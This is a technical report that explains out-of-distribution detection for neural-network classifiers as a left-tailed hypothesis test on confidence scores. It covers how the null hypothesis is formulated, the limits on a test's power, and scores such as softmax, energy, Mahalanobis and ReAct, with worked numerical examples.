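# Single-sample out-of-distribution detection as a left-tailed test on classifier confidence scores

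## What the test is for, and the ideas it uses

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising, while a trained classifier is in use, inputs that its training did not prepare it for. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes, and the list usually has no entry for "something else". In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested a network trained on handwritten digits with pictures of printed letters and images of random noise. The network could only answer with a digit, and the probability it assigned to its answer averaged 92% for the letters and 91% for the noise.

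A deployed classifier needs a way to reject inputs it wasn't built to handle. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) give the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies, which it should reject instead of labelling as a dish. Similarly, a self-driving car should warn the driver and hand over control. One common safeguard gives every input a confidence score, which is higher when the input fits the classifier better, and discards the prediction when the score is unusually low. In statistical terms, this is a hypothesis test on a sample of one.

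### Logits, softmax and the predicted label

A neural-network classifier typically ends by computing one number, called a logit, for each class. A logit can be any number, and a larger one favours its class more. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The class with the largest probability is the predicted label.

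Suppose a classifier trained to recognise cats, dogs and horses gives a photograph of a cat the logits 4, 1 and 0. Softmax takes their exponentials, 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, and divides each by the total, 58.3, which gives probabilities of 93.6% for cat, 4.7% for dog and 1.7% for horse. Now suppose a photograph of a bicycle produces the logits −1, −4 and −5. Each is 5 lower than before, which divides every exponential and their total by the same factor, so the probabilities are unchanged. Because the three probabilities must add up to 100%, the 93.6% means only that the picture fits cat better than dog or horse, and the picture may not resemble any of them.

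The exponential in softmax adds to the problem. With two other classes at a logit of zero, raising the leading logit from 1 to 3 raises its class's probability from 58% to 91%. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute much of the misplaced confidence to this steepness, because small additions to the logits change the probabilities a lot. As a result, the classes rarely get equal probabilities, even when they should.

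The top probability still helps distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. In their experiment, a randomly chosen digit had a higher top probability than a randomly chosen letter about 85% of the time, where chance would give 50%. So a top probability of 92% sounds high but is often low for a digit. It is therefore useful to compare an input's score with the scores that familiar inputs receive, as a hypothesis test does.

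### What can change

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, meaning the same source with the same probabilities of producing each kind of input and label. It is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from any other distribution, which can happen in several different situations.

The bicycle belongs to a novel class, meaning one that is not on the classifier's list. This change is usually called semantic shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) distinguishes it from covariate shift, in which the categories stay the same while other features of the images change. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate covariate shift with a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. A camera that starts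 to blur has a similar effect, as does a car built for American roads and imported to Britain. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, *p(x)*, changes, while the probability of each label given the input, *p(y|x)*, stays the same.

Label shift changes only how often each class appears. If most of the photographs start to come from a riding school, horses become common but look the same as before, so *p(y)* changes while *p(x|y)* does not. Yang and colleagues and Hodge and colleagues also use "label shift" for the arrival of new classes. Below, the term always means changed class frequencies, as in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018).

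A detector need not reject every input that differs from the training data. Most work in the field aims to detect novel classes, for which the classifier has no right answer available. Covariate shift is more contentious, since people generally want a cat classifier to keep working at night, and a detector that rejects every night-time cat would prevent that. Yang and colleagues suggest that detection should target inputs to which the model cannot, or should not, generalise, but for high-risk uses such as medical imaging they accept a much stricter policy of rejecting anything that departs from the training distribution. Some changes are harmless, such as a mild corruption of the images that does not affect the classifier's accuracy.

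It also matters whether a single input differs from the training data or the source of all the inputs has changed. Lipton and colleagues describe a pneumonia predictor trained in August on chest X-rays, of which 0.1% showed the disease. In January the predictor flags 5% of a week's patients. Each January X-ray may look ordinary, because the training set had pneumonia cases too. The evidence that the source has changed is the proportion of patients flagged, which can't be seen in one image. The selfie in the food app is an anomaly, a single input that plainly does not belong, in a stream that may otherwise be unchanged. Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024) note in *Combine and Conquer* that single-sample detection, which scores one input at a time, suits anomalies but is poorly adapted to detecting distribution shift, which can set in gradually or suddenly.

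### A hypothesis test on one loaf

A hypothesis test is a procedure for deciding whether an observation is too unusual to be explained by ordinary variation. Suppose the weights of a bakery's loaves follow a bell curve with a mean of 800 g and a standard deviation of 20 g. An inspector picks up one loaf, and it weighs 764 g.

The null hypothesis is that the loaf came from normal production. The alternative is that it did not, for example because somebody used too little dough. The test statistic is the number the inspector computes from the observation, which here is the loaf's weight. Before looking at the weight, the inspector fixes the level α, the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true. Loaves made with too little dough are light, so only low weights count as evidence against the null hypothesis. If α is 5%, the threshold is the weight that 5% of normal loaves fall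 below, about 767 g. The loaf weighs less than that, so the inspector rejects the null hypothesis.

The p-value expresses the same result on a common scale. It is the probability that a normal loaf would weigh 764 g or less, here 3.6%, and the inspector rejects when it is at most α. It is not the probability that this loaf is normal, which would also depend on how common short-weighted loaves are, and the test doesn't use that information.

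Power is the probability of rejecting when the alternative is true, and it depends on which alternative that is. If a fault produces loaves averaging 730 g with the same spread, 97% of them fall below the threshold. If the fault is smaller and the loaves average 790 g, only about 13% do. The inspector can set the level by studying normal loaves alone, but cannot learn the power that way. The designer of an OOD detector has the same problem, because they cannot know what strange inputs will arrive.

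This was a one-sided test, specifically a left-tailed one, because it rejects only at the low end. A right-tailed test would look for overweight loaves. An inspector worried about both underweight and overweight loaves would run a two-sided test, which splits the 5% between the two ends and puts the thresholds near 761 g and 839 g. The 764 g loaf passes that test but fails the left-tailed one at the same 5% level, so the choice of tail needs to be justified.

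For a classifier, the loaf corresponds to an input, the weight to the confidence score, and normal production to the distribution the training data came from.

### From Chow's reject option to the left-tailed test

The idea of letting a classifier decline to classify an input is older than modern neural networks. In *Classification with Reject Option*, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) trace it to C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, who published "An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions" in 1957. Chow's paper, reprinted in IEEE Press' *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), is about machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. Chow treated recognition as a test among several hypotheses, one per character, and added the option of rejecting the input.

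Chow penalizes misreading a character more than rejecting it, and rejecting it more than reading it correctly. For example, the penalties might be 10, 1 and 0. If the most probable character has probability *p*, accepting it then carries an average penalty of 10 × (1 − *p*) and rejecting it carries a penalty of 1, so the machine should reject whenever *p* is below 0.9. Chow proved that a rule of this form, which rejects when the largest probability is below a constant, has the lowest error rate of any rule that rejects equally often.

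Chow's rule is very close in form to the test on a confidence score. But Chow assumed that every mark on the document is one of the known characters, perhaps badly printed, and that the probabilities over those characters add up to 1. His rule can handle a smudge that might be a 3 or an 8, but his model doesn't cover a letter where a numeral should be. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, where the model can't reliably decide the answer in that region, from novelty rejection, where the input is too unlike the training examples. The bicycle with a 93.6% probability of being a cat shows how an input can need novelty rejection while passing any reasonable test for ambiguity.

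Hendrycks and Gimpel applied the largest-probability rule to neural networks, using the maximum softmax probability as the score. They tested it on images, text and speech, for detecting both novel inputs and ordinary mistakes. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the phrase "out-of-distribution detection" and describes their score as a baseline that was still not trivial to beat. However, Chow's optimality proof does not carry over to this score, because it requires the true probabilities of the known characters, and the softmax output for a picture of a bicycle does not provide them.

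Hypothesis-testing terms entered this literature later. In *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection*, Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021) complained that recent detectors came without a stated hypothesis to test or useful guarantees about errors. Their method returns a p-value for each input. They present their tests as right-tailed because their statistic grows as the input becomes more unusual. Dadalto and colleagues use a score that grows with confidence, so their test is left-tailed. Flipping the sign of the score converts one form into the other. The left-tailed test rejects input *x* if *s(x)* ≤ γ, where *s(x)* is the input's score and γ is the threshold, and otherwise keeps the classifier's prediction.

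### Which inputs are "positive"?

Much of the literature labels in-distribution inputs as positive, so a "true positive" is a familiar input that the detector let through. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) use this convention in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still does. A newcomer would expect a "positive" to be a detected OOD input, because a positive medical test means that the test found something. Haroush and colleagues do count OOD inputs as positive.

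Suppose a detector rejects 50 of 1,000 familiar inputs and 600 of 1,000 unfamiliar ones. The two conventions describe this result as follows.

| What happened | ID counted as positive | OOD counted as positive |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of ID inputs kept | true positive rate 95% | true negative rate 95% |
| 5% of ID inputs rejected | false negative rate 5% | false positive rate 5% |
| 60% of OOD inputs rejected | true negative rate 60% | true positive rate 60% |
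| 40% of OOD inputs kept | false positive rate 40% | false negative rate 40% |

Papers differ on whether ID or OOD inputs count as positive, so the "false positive rate" in the example can be either 40% or 5%. The ambiguity is worse for FPR95, a popular summary that gives the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. *In or Out?* (2023) defines it as the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted when the threshold keeps 95% of ID inputs, which is 40% in the example. The opposite convention defines it as the share of ID inputs rejected when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. The two definitions use different thresholds, so one figure can't be converted into the other without the underlying scores.

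*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) documents the split, and *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) points out that papers switch between the two versions of FPR95 without saying so, even when they cite one another. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) defines FPR95 as the share of OOD inputs mistaken for familiar ones but links it to "false alarms", although these errors are missed detections. The AUROC, a common measure, avoids this problem. It is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, and Hendrycks and Gimpel show that its value is the same whichever class is treated as positive, provided the sign of the score is flipped too.

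The older statistical terms are safer, so the rest of this report uses them. The false-alarm rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that the test rejects (5% in the example), and power is the share of out-of-distribution inputs that it rejects (60%).

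## What the null and alternative hypotheses say

The bakery inspector's null hypothesis was that the loaf came from normal production. Researchers have written the corresponding hypothesis for a classifier in several ways, and whether a detector should reject certain inputs depends on the version they choose.

Dadalto and colleagues write theirs about pairs. Let *X* be an input, *Y* its true label and *Ŷ* the label that the classifier predicts. A source distribution *p* produced the training data, which are pairs of an input and a true label. A target distribution *q* produces the data that the classifier meets in use. With "~" meaning "follows the distribution", the hypotheses are

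H₀: (*X*, *Ŷ*) ~ *p* against H_A: (*X*, *Ŷ*) ~ *q*.

Taken literally, this null hypothesis is false even when nothing has changed, because *p* describes true labels and *Ŷ* is a prediction. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, correctly labels 76.1% of the validation photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For most of the other 23.9%, the photograph and the predicted label form a pair that *p* would rarely or never produce, such as a picture of a cat with the label "dog". *Ŷ* follows the distribution of *Y* only if the classifier is always right, and even the best possible classifier makes mistakes when labels are ambiguous. If a smudge on a cheque is a 3 in 60% of cases and an 8 in the rest, the best classifier always reads it as a 3 and is wrong 40% of the time.

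Replacing *p* with the distribution of (*X*, *Ŷ*) on in-distribution inputs would repair the mismatch, but the predicted label would then add no information. The classifier computes *Ŷ* from *X*, so the distribution of *X* determines the distribution of the pair.

The detector computes *s(x)* and compares it with the scores of held-out in-distribution inputs, including those the same classifier got wrong. So the hypothesis under test is that *s(X)* follows its null distribution, the distribution of the score on in-distribution inputs. This is weaker than the hypothesis that the input comes from the source, because inputs from elsewhere can have scores that follow the same distribution.

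### Distributions, classes and outputs

Other formulations leave the label out from the start. *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses *P₀* for the distribution of in-distribution inputs alone. Its null hypothesis is *x* ~ *P₀*, and its alternative is that *x* does not follow *P₀*. *TSRE* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the same hypotheses but writes them as *x* ∈ *P₀* and *x* ∉ *P₀*, the notation for set membership. This is a little misleading, because two distributions can produce the same image, one rarely and the other often. Membership makes sense for the support of *P₀*, roughly the set of inputs it can produce, but "outside the support" is a much narrower alternative than "from another distribution".

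Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DSDE*, write the alternative as *x* ~ *Q*, where *Q* differs from the training distribution. This is logically equivalent to Zhu and colleagues' version, but it shows more clearly how little the alternative specifies. *Q* could be random noise or the training distribution with a slightly higher proportion of cats.

Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, work with object detectors, which draw a box around each object in an image and name its class. Their null hypothesis is that the box covers an object of a known class, and their alternative is that it covers an object of any other class. A giraffe that the detector labels "horse" with 96% confidence falls under the alternative. A car cut off by the edge of the picture is still a car, so it falls under the null. (They calibrate the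 test separately for boxes of different sizes and positions, because the scores of known objects vary with both.)

Under this formulation, the scene and photographic style should not determine the test's outcome. In practice they might, because the familiar and unfamiliar images in the standard benchmark come from different datasets, and a score could separate them using differences between the datasets. Lee and colleagues therefore test scores on boxes that contain no object. A score that depends only on objects should have an AUROC of 0.5 on these boxes.

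Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2023), in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Detection via Multiple Testing*, object to hypotheses about the input alone for a different reason. In their view, such hypotheses describe outlier detection, whereas a safeguard should flag untrustworthy outputs of a particular model. They define an input as in-distribution if it and its true label together fit the joint distribution of inputs and the model's predictions. An ordinary photograph of a cat that the model classifies as a dog is then out-of-distribution, because its true label is "cat" but the model's distribution pairs it with "dog".

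Nobody knows the true label when the input arrives, so this test can't be run as written. Substituting the predicted label and the training data doesn't work either, because a model that fits its training data almost perfectly will reproduce the training labels, and the comparison then no longer depends on the model. Magesh and colleagues conclude that a detector needs other scores computed from inside the model. They give each score its own null hypothesis, that the score follows its in-distribution law. In practice, the formulation of Dadalto and colleagues reduces to the same hypothesis.

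The differences between the formulations matter when an input shows a familiar class in an unfamiliar style. Suppose the classifier for cats, dogs and horses was trained only on photographs and then receives a pencil drawing of a cat. The table gives the correct decision under each formulation for this input and three others.

| Input | Null of Zhu and colleagues (input distribution) | Null of Lee and colleagues (object class) | Null of Magesh and colleagues (input and true label) |
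|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a cat, labelled "cat" | keep | keep | keep |
| Drawing of a cat, labelled "cat" | reject | keep | reject |
| Photograph of a cat, labelled "dog" | keep | keep | reject |
| Photograph of a bicycle, labelled "cat" | reject | reject | reject |

The drawing is also a difficult case for Magesh and colleagues. Their hypotheses put it under the alternative because drawings do not come from the training distribution. But their stated aim is to catch inputs that may produce confident errors, and the classifier labels this drawing correctly.

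Whether it is better to keep or reject a drawing of a known class depends on the classifier. Dadalto and colleagues use drawings as an example of covariate shift and measured accuracy on ImageNet-R, a set of cartoons, paintings, origami and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Restricted to those 200 classes, ResNet-50 labelled 36.2% of the renditions correctly. A perfect test of class membership would therefore keep about 64 mislabelled images in every 100, because it would keep them all. The 36 correctly labelled images would be lost under a perfect test of the input distribution, which would reject every rendition. The largest model in the comparison, a vision transformer, labelled 64.3% correctly, so rejecting everything would discard far more correct predictions. An AUROC on such images is hard to interpret without first deciding whether the test should keep or reject them.

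### A target distribution that contains the source

Dadalto and colleagues describe the target distribution as a mixture:

*q* = (1 − β)*p* + β*v*.

Here *v* is the distribution of the new material and β, between 0 and 1, is its share of the inputs. Each input comes from *v* with probability β and is an ordinary draw from *p* with probability 1 − β. The inputs are unchanged at β = 0 and come entirely from *v* at β = 1.

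If 2% of the uploads to the food app are selfies, β is 0.02. Every upload then follows *q*, so the alternative hypothesis is true of all of them, although 98% are ordinary pictures of meals. If a test keeps one of these meal pictures, that formally counts as a missed detection, even though the app's owner would want to keep it. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, a 2022 paper by Fang, Li and colleagues, uses the same kind of mixture, but its detector has to work out which component each input came from. The natural alternative is therefore *v* when testing for an individual anomaly and *q* when testing for a change in the source.

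Dadalto and colleagues also assume that *v* differs from *p* by at least some amount δ in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The distance between *q* and *p* is β times the distance between *v* and *p*, so the target distribution *q* can still be close to the source *p* if only a small share β of inputs comes from *v*, even if those inputs are very strange.

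The mixture fits selfies among meals well. It fits less well when the bakery's loaves all become slightly lighter, with the average falling from 800 g to 790 g, because no share of production stays unchanged. The formula then holds only with β = 1 and *v* equal to the new distribution, which is about 0.2 from the old one in total variation. If δ is larger than that distance, the assumption excludes this change.

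### Why no test has power against every alternative

An unspecified alternative looks attractively general, since it seems to cover whatever might arrive. But no test can have power against everything it covers.

Any test with a false-alarm rate above zero has zero power against some distribution that differs from the source distribution *P*. If *A* is the set of inputs the test accepts, one such distribution is *Q*, obtained by drawing from *P* and discarding any input outside *A*. A test at the 5% level rejects an input from *P* with probability 5% but never rejects one from *Q*, so the two distributions differ. Against *Q*, the test does worse than rejecting 5% of inputs at random, which would have 5% power.

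In the bakery, this happens if somebody starts throwing away every loaf of 767 g or less before the inspector arrives. Production has changed, and the average loaf is now about 2 g heavier, but no loaf the inspector picks up will fail.

This *Q* can be arbitrarily different from *P* and still go undetected. Suppose a camera freezes and keeps sending the same clear picture of a cat. If that picture scores well, the test will accept every frame. A rule that rejected exactly this picture would catch the fault with almost no false alarms, but nobody could have known to write it in advance. The argument shows that every test misses some distribution, not that any single distribution escapes all tests.

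Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) give a related result in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. They let the score use perfect knowledge of *P*, so a badly estimated model cannot explain the result. They mainly assume that the score loses some information, meaning that for a non-negligible share of score values, different inputs receive the same score. They then build *Q* by keeping the score's distribution the same and changing how often each input appears among the inputs that share a score. *Q* differs from *P*, but the scores have the same distribution under both, so power equals the false-alarm rate at every threshold and the AUROC is 0.5.

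Their example uses points in a plane. *P* is a bell-shaped cloud centred on the origin and equally spread in all directions. The score is the logarithm of *P*'s density, which depends only on a point's distance from the origin. *Q* is formed by flipping the sign of the second coordinate of every point whose two coordinates have opposite signs. This moves all the points into two opposite quarters of the plane without changing their distances from the origin, so the score cannot distinguish *Q* from *P*.

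A different score could distinguish *Q* from *P*. The product of the two coordinates is always positive under *Q* but positive only half the time under *P*, so a test that rejects large products at the 5% level has 10% power. No 5% test can do better, because *Q* never gives a set of points more than twice the probability that *P* gives it. Zhang and colleagues make the general point that when an out-distribution overlaps with the in-distribution, no test can separate single draws from the two without error. If a designer could name one *Q*, the Neyman–Pearson lemma would identify the most powerful test against it, but that test may be useless against another out-distribution.

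Zhang and colleagues argue that the out-distributions people care about usually don't overlap with the training distribution, though they concede that this assumption is untestable. For example, nobody would expect sampling from a collection of animal and vehicle photographs to ever produce a house number. If the assumption holds and the detector knows *P* exactly, detection is easy because the detector can reject any input with zero density under *P*.

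Real detectors have to learn about *P* from a finite sample, and small errors can make them fail. Suppose *P* is uniform over a million possible inputs, and 10,000 other inputs are out-of-distribution. If a model spreads 1% of the total probability evenly over those 10,000 and the rest evenly over the million, it gives each out-of-distribution input a slightly higher probability than any input from *P*.

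Fang and colleagues study whether an algorithm can learn to detect OOD inputs, which they define as inputs whose true class is not among the classifier's classes. These inputs occur in an unknown proportion. The algorithm uses only in-distribution training data to select a rule from a fixed collection. Detection is learnable for a family of in- and out-distribution pairs if, as the training set grows, the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest that the collection allows, at a rate that holds for the whole family.

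If the family contains every possible pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions, detection is not learnable with any collection of rules that offers a real choice of which inputs to accept. One reason is that the two distributions can overlap. Suppose some rules in the collection make essentially no errors on familiar inputs, and others make essentially none on unfamiliar inputs, as a rule that rejects everything would. When the distributions overlap, no single rule can do both. Which error matters more depends on the proportion of unfamiliar inputs, which cannot be estimated from the training data.

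Fang and colleagues prove that detection can still be unlearnable for the family of all non-overlapping pairs, under three conditions on the collection of rules. Each input must have at least one rule that rejects it, there must be no upper limit on how many inputs a rule can accept, and the collection must have finite VC dimension, a standard measure of its flexibility. Finite VC dimension normally helps, because it makes ordinary classification learnable. In a follow-up, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) prove impossibility theorems in a version of the theory fitted to common evaluation measures.

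Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthen the negative result. They show that non-overlap is still not enough for learnability when the rules are unrestricted and the amount of training data needed can vary from case to case without a common bound. The difficulty is that any finite training set is compatible with infinitely many pairs of distributions, and an algorithm that guards against all of them has to reject many familiar inputs.

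They also show that it helps if every unfamiliar input lies more than some known distance τ from every familiar one. The detector can then accept only inputs within τ of a training example, so it never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it accepts more of the familiar ones as the training set grows. Smoothness assumptions on either distribution can help in a similar way. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data and benchmarks may have properties of this kind, which would explain why detectors work reasonably well in practice despite the theorems. That seems plausible for selfies and meals, but it is less reassuring for an unfamiliar species that resembles a familiar one. Fang and colleagues leave open when detection is feasible in such cases.

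### What it means when the test does not reject

Magesh and colleagues point out that nobody can guarantee a test's power without prior information about the out-distributions. This limits what we can conclude when an input passes the test.

A p-value close to 0 is evidence against the null hypothesis, but a large one is not evidence in its favour. If an input has a p-value of 0.8, its score is at least as high as about 80% of familiar scores. An unfamiliar input can easily score that high, as the bicycle did when it received the same 93.6% as a cat. How strongly a pass supports the null hypothesis depends on how often unfamiliar inputs also pass.

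Suppose the food app receives 900 photos of meals and 100 selfies, and the test has a 5% false-alarm rate and 60% power against selfies. Then 855 meals and 40 selfies pass. Selfies fall from 10% of all uploads to 4.5% of those that pass, so passing is some evidence that an upload shows food. If the power is only 5%, 95 selfies pass and their share stays at 10%. With zero power, as in the construction above, all 100 selfies pass and their share rises to 10.5%, so uploads that pass are slightly more likely to be selfies than uploads overall.

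In all three cases, the app's owner sees only an upload that the detector kept. To tell the cases apart, the owner would need to know the test's power against the unfamiliar inputs that the app receives. Without that knowledge, it would be a mistake to record the upload as "confirmed in-distribution".

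## Confidence scores: how fit to the classifier is measured

The power of the test depends heavily on the score, because the test uses nothing else about an input. Dadalto and colleagues write the score as *s(x, f)*, a function that reduces an input *x* and a classifier *f* to one number. A 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph contains about 150,000 numbers, so this reduction discards a great deal of information. If two photographs have the same score, the test must keep both or reject both, however different they look.

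The test's decisions depend only on the order of the scores and where the threshold falls in that order. Doubling every score, or taking its logarithm, does not change these decisions if the threshold changes in the same way, so a new formula helps only if it ranks some inputs differently. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) accordingly treat a confidence function as a way of ranking inputs in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*.

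Most scores use the network's features, its logits, or both. The features are the list of numbers that the layers before the final one compute from the input. ResNet-50 has 2,048 of them. The final layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant.

### Scores from the outputs

The maximum softmax probability is the largest of the class probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ. Entropy uses all of them. It is −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ log *p*ₙ), with natural logarithms here and below, and it grows as the probability spreads more evenly over the classes. Suppose the top class has 60%. The entropy is 0.67 if one other class has the remaining 40%, and 0.95 if two other classes have 20% each, but the maximum softmax probability is 0.6 in both cases. With only two classes, the two scores always rank inputs identically.

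The maximum logit score is the largest of the logits *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ, without softmax. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) uses all the logits. It defines an input's energy as −log[exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*ₙ)], which should be low for familiar inputs, and uses the negated energy as the score.

The photographs of the cat and the bicycle show how these scores differ. Each of the bicycle's logits is 5 lower than the cat's.

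| Score | Formula | Cat (logits 4, 1, 0) | Bicycle (logits −1, −4, −5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | max *p*ₖ | 0.936 | 0.936 |
| Negated entropy | *p*₁ log *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ log *p*ₙ | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| Maximum logit | max *z*ₖ | 4 | −1 |
| Negated energy | log[exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*ₙ)] | 4.07 | −0.93 |

Adding a constant *c* to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but raises the negated energy by *c*, because the negated energy is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials, and that sum is multiplied by exp(*c*). No threshold on the softmax probabilities can separate these two photographs, but any energy threshold between −0.93 and 4.07 does.

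Liu and colleagues show that the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the maximum logit minus the negated energy. For the cat this is 4 − 4.07, and for the bicycle it is −1 + 0.93, so both come to −0.07. Both terms tend to be higher for familiar inputs, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, gave one of those pictures a top probability of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number 0.99. Their negated energies differed more, at 11.19 and 7.11.

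ODIN, another common score, slightly alters the input and divides the logits by a constant before applying softmax. The division does not help with the bicycle, because the same amount added to every logit still cancels in the softmax.

The negated energy exceeds the maximum logit by at most log *n* (1.10 with three classes), so the two scores often give similar rankings. They differ when several classes fit well. An image of a cat and a dog might have the logits 4, 4 and 0, while a clear image of a cat might have 4, 0 and 0. The maximum logit is 4 for both. The negated energy is higher for the image with two animals (4.70 against 4.04), but its maximum softmax probability is much lower (50% against 96%).

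An input can be familiar and still hard to label. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, criticise output-based scores for treating uncertainty about the label as evidence that the input is out of distribution. The energy score avoids that mistake for the picture of the cat and the dog, but it can still be high for an unfamiliar input that produces large logits.

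The case for energy also depends on familiar inputs having larger logits. Liu and colleagues argue that training causes this by raising the logit of the correct class, but the usual training loss depends only on the differences between logits, not their overall level. Liu and colleagues also describe energy as aligned with the probability density of the inputs. This is true of a density defined from the energy itself, but ordinary classifier training does not fit that density to the data. The difference in logit size therefore needs to be checked for each network.

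### Scores from the features

The logits omit some of the information in the features. ResNet-50 maps 2,048 features to logits for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit. A score computed from the features can detect such a change.

The Mahalanobis score measures how far an input's features are from the nearest class mean, relative to how much familiar features usually vary:

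*s(x)* = −minₖ (*h* − *μ*ₖ)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*ₖ).

Here *h* is the input's feature vector and *μ*ₖ is the mean feature vector of the training inputs in class *k*. The covariance matrix *C* describes how much the features vary around their class means, and how they vary together.

Suppose there are two uncorrelated features, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 within each class. An input 3 units from the nearest class mean along the first feature has a squared Mahalanobis distance of (3/2)² = 2.25. An input 2 units away along the second feature is closer in Euclidean distance, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is (2/0.5)² = 16, because familiar inputs rarely vary that much along that feature.

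*Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (Anthony and Kamnitsas, 2024) estimates a separate covariance matrix for each class. With 2,048 features, each matrix has about two million distinct entries, so many other versions of the Mahalanobis score share one matrix across all classes to have more data for estimating it. The relative Mahalanobis score also uses the distance to a single distribution fitted to all the training data, which reduces the influence of variation common to every class.

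A class mean can be misleading when the class has several distinct forms. Suppose half the training pictures of horses show the whole animal and half show only the head, and these groups are at −3 and 3 on some feature. Their mean is 0, where there are no horses. An input at 0 has the best possible Mahalanobis score, but it is 3 units from the nearest training example. The nearest-neighbour score avoids this problem because it uses the distance to the closest training input, or to the *k*-th closest, and requires no assumption about the shape of a class. But the detector has to store and search the training features.

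Cosine similarity compares the directions of two feature vectors, regardless of their lengths. The score is the largest cosine between the input's feature vector and a vector representing each class, such as the class mean. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way, so their cosine is 1 even though they are 5 units apart. Ignoring length is useful if it mostly reflects irrelevant properties such as contrast, but it makes unfamiliar inputs harder to detect if they differ mainly in having shorter feature vectors.

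All of these scores depend on the network having learned features that separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. The network could tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs, and its features for cats and dogs overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. Scores computed from the logits can't recover the difference, because the network computes the logits from the same features.

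Even when the necessary features are present, irrelevant ones can obscure them in a distance score. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions that worked best for a particular unfamiliar dataset, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than 10 percentage points on average for networks trained on ImageNet. But those directions worked worse on other datasets, so a designer can't choose them in advance without knowing what data will arrive.

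### Scores that use both

*ReAct* (2021) replaces every feature value above a limit *c* with *c* before the network computes the logits. An output-based score such as energy then uses the new logits. The designer sets *c* from familiar data, for example so that 90% of familiar feature values are below it.

Clipping limits the few extreme values that unfamiliar inputs can produce. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that ResNet-50's average feature values are nearly equal across the 2,048 features for ImageNet photographs, but vary much more for unfamiliar images, with sharp positive peaks.

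Suppose the logit for "cat" is the sum of three features. A cat with features 1.2, 0.9 and 1.1 has a logit of 3.2. An unfamiliar object with features 0.1, 0.2 and 5.0 has a logit of 5.3, mostly from one feature. Clipping each feature at *c* = 1.5 leaves the cat's logit at 3.2 and lowers the object's to 1.8. ReAct can't lower the logit of an unfamiliar input if none of its features exceed *c*. Later methods also clip low values. Zhu and colleagues keep each feature within a range around its mean, and Gao and colleagues adjust that range for each feature and shift it when the values are skewed.

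*ViM* (2022), short for virtual-logit matching, adds an imaginary class whose logit is large when the features are unusual. It finds the principal subspace, the set of directions in which the training features vary most. *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) uses 1,000 directions for networks with 2,048 or more features. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), the residual, which is the part of an input's feature vector outside this subspace, contains information lost in the logits.

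ViM multiplies the length of the residual by a constant *α* to get the virtual logit. It sets *α* so that the average virtual logit on the training data equals the average maximum logit, since otherwise one could be much larger than the other. It then applies softmax to all the logits, including the virtual one, and takes the probability of the imaginary class.

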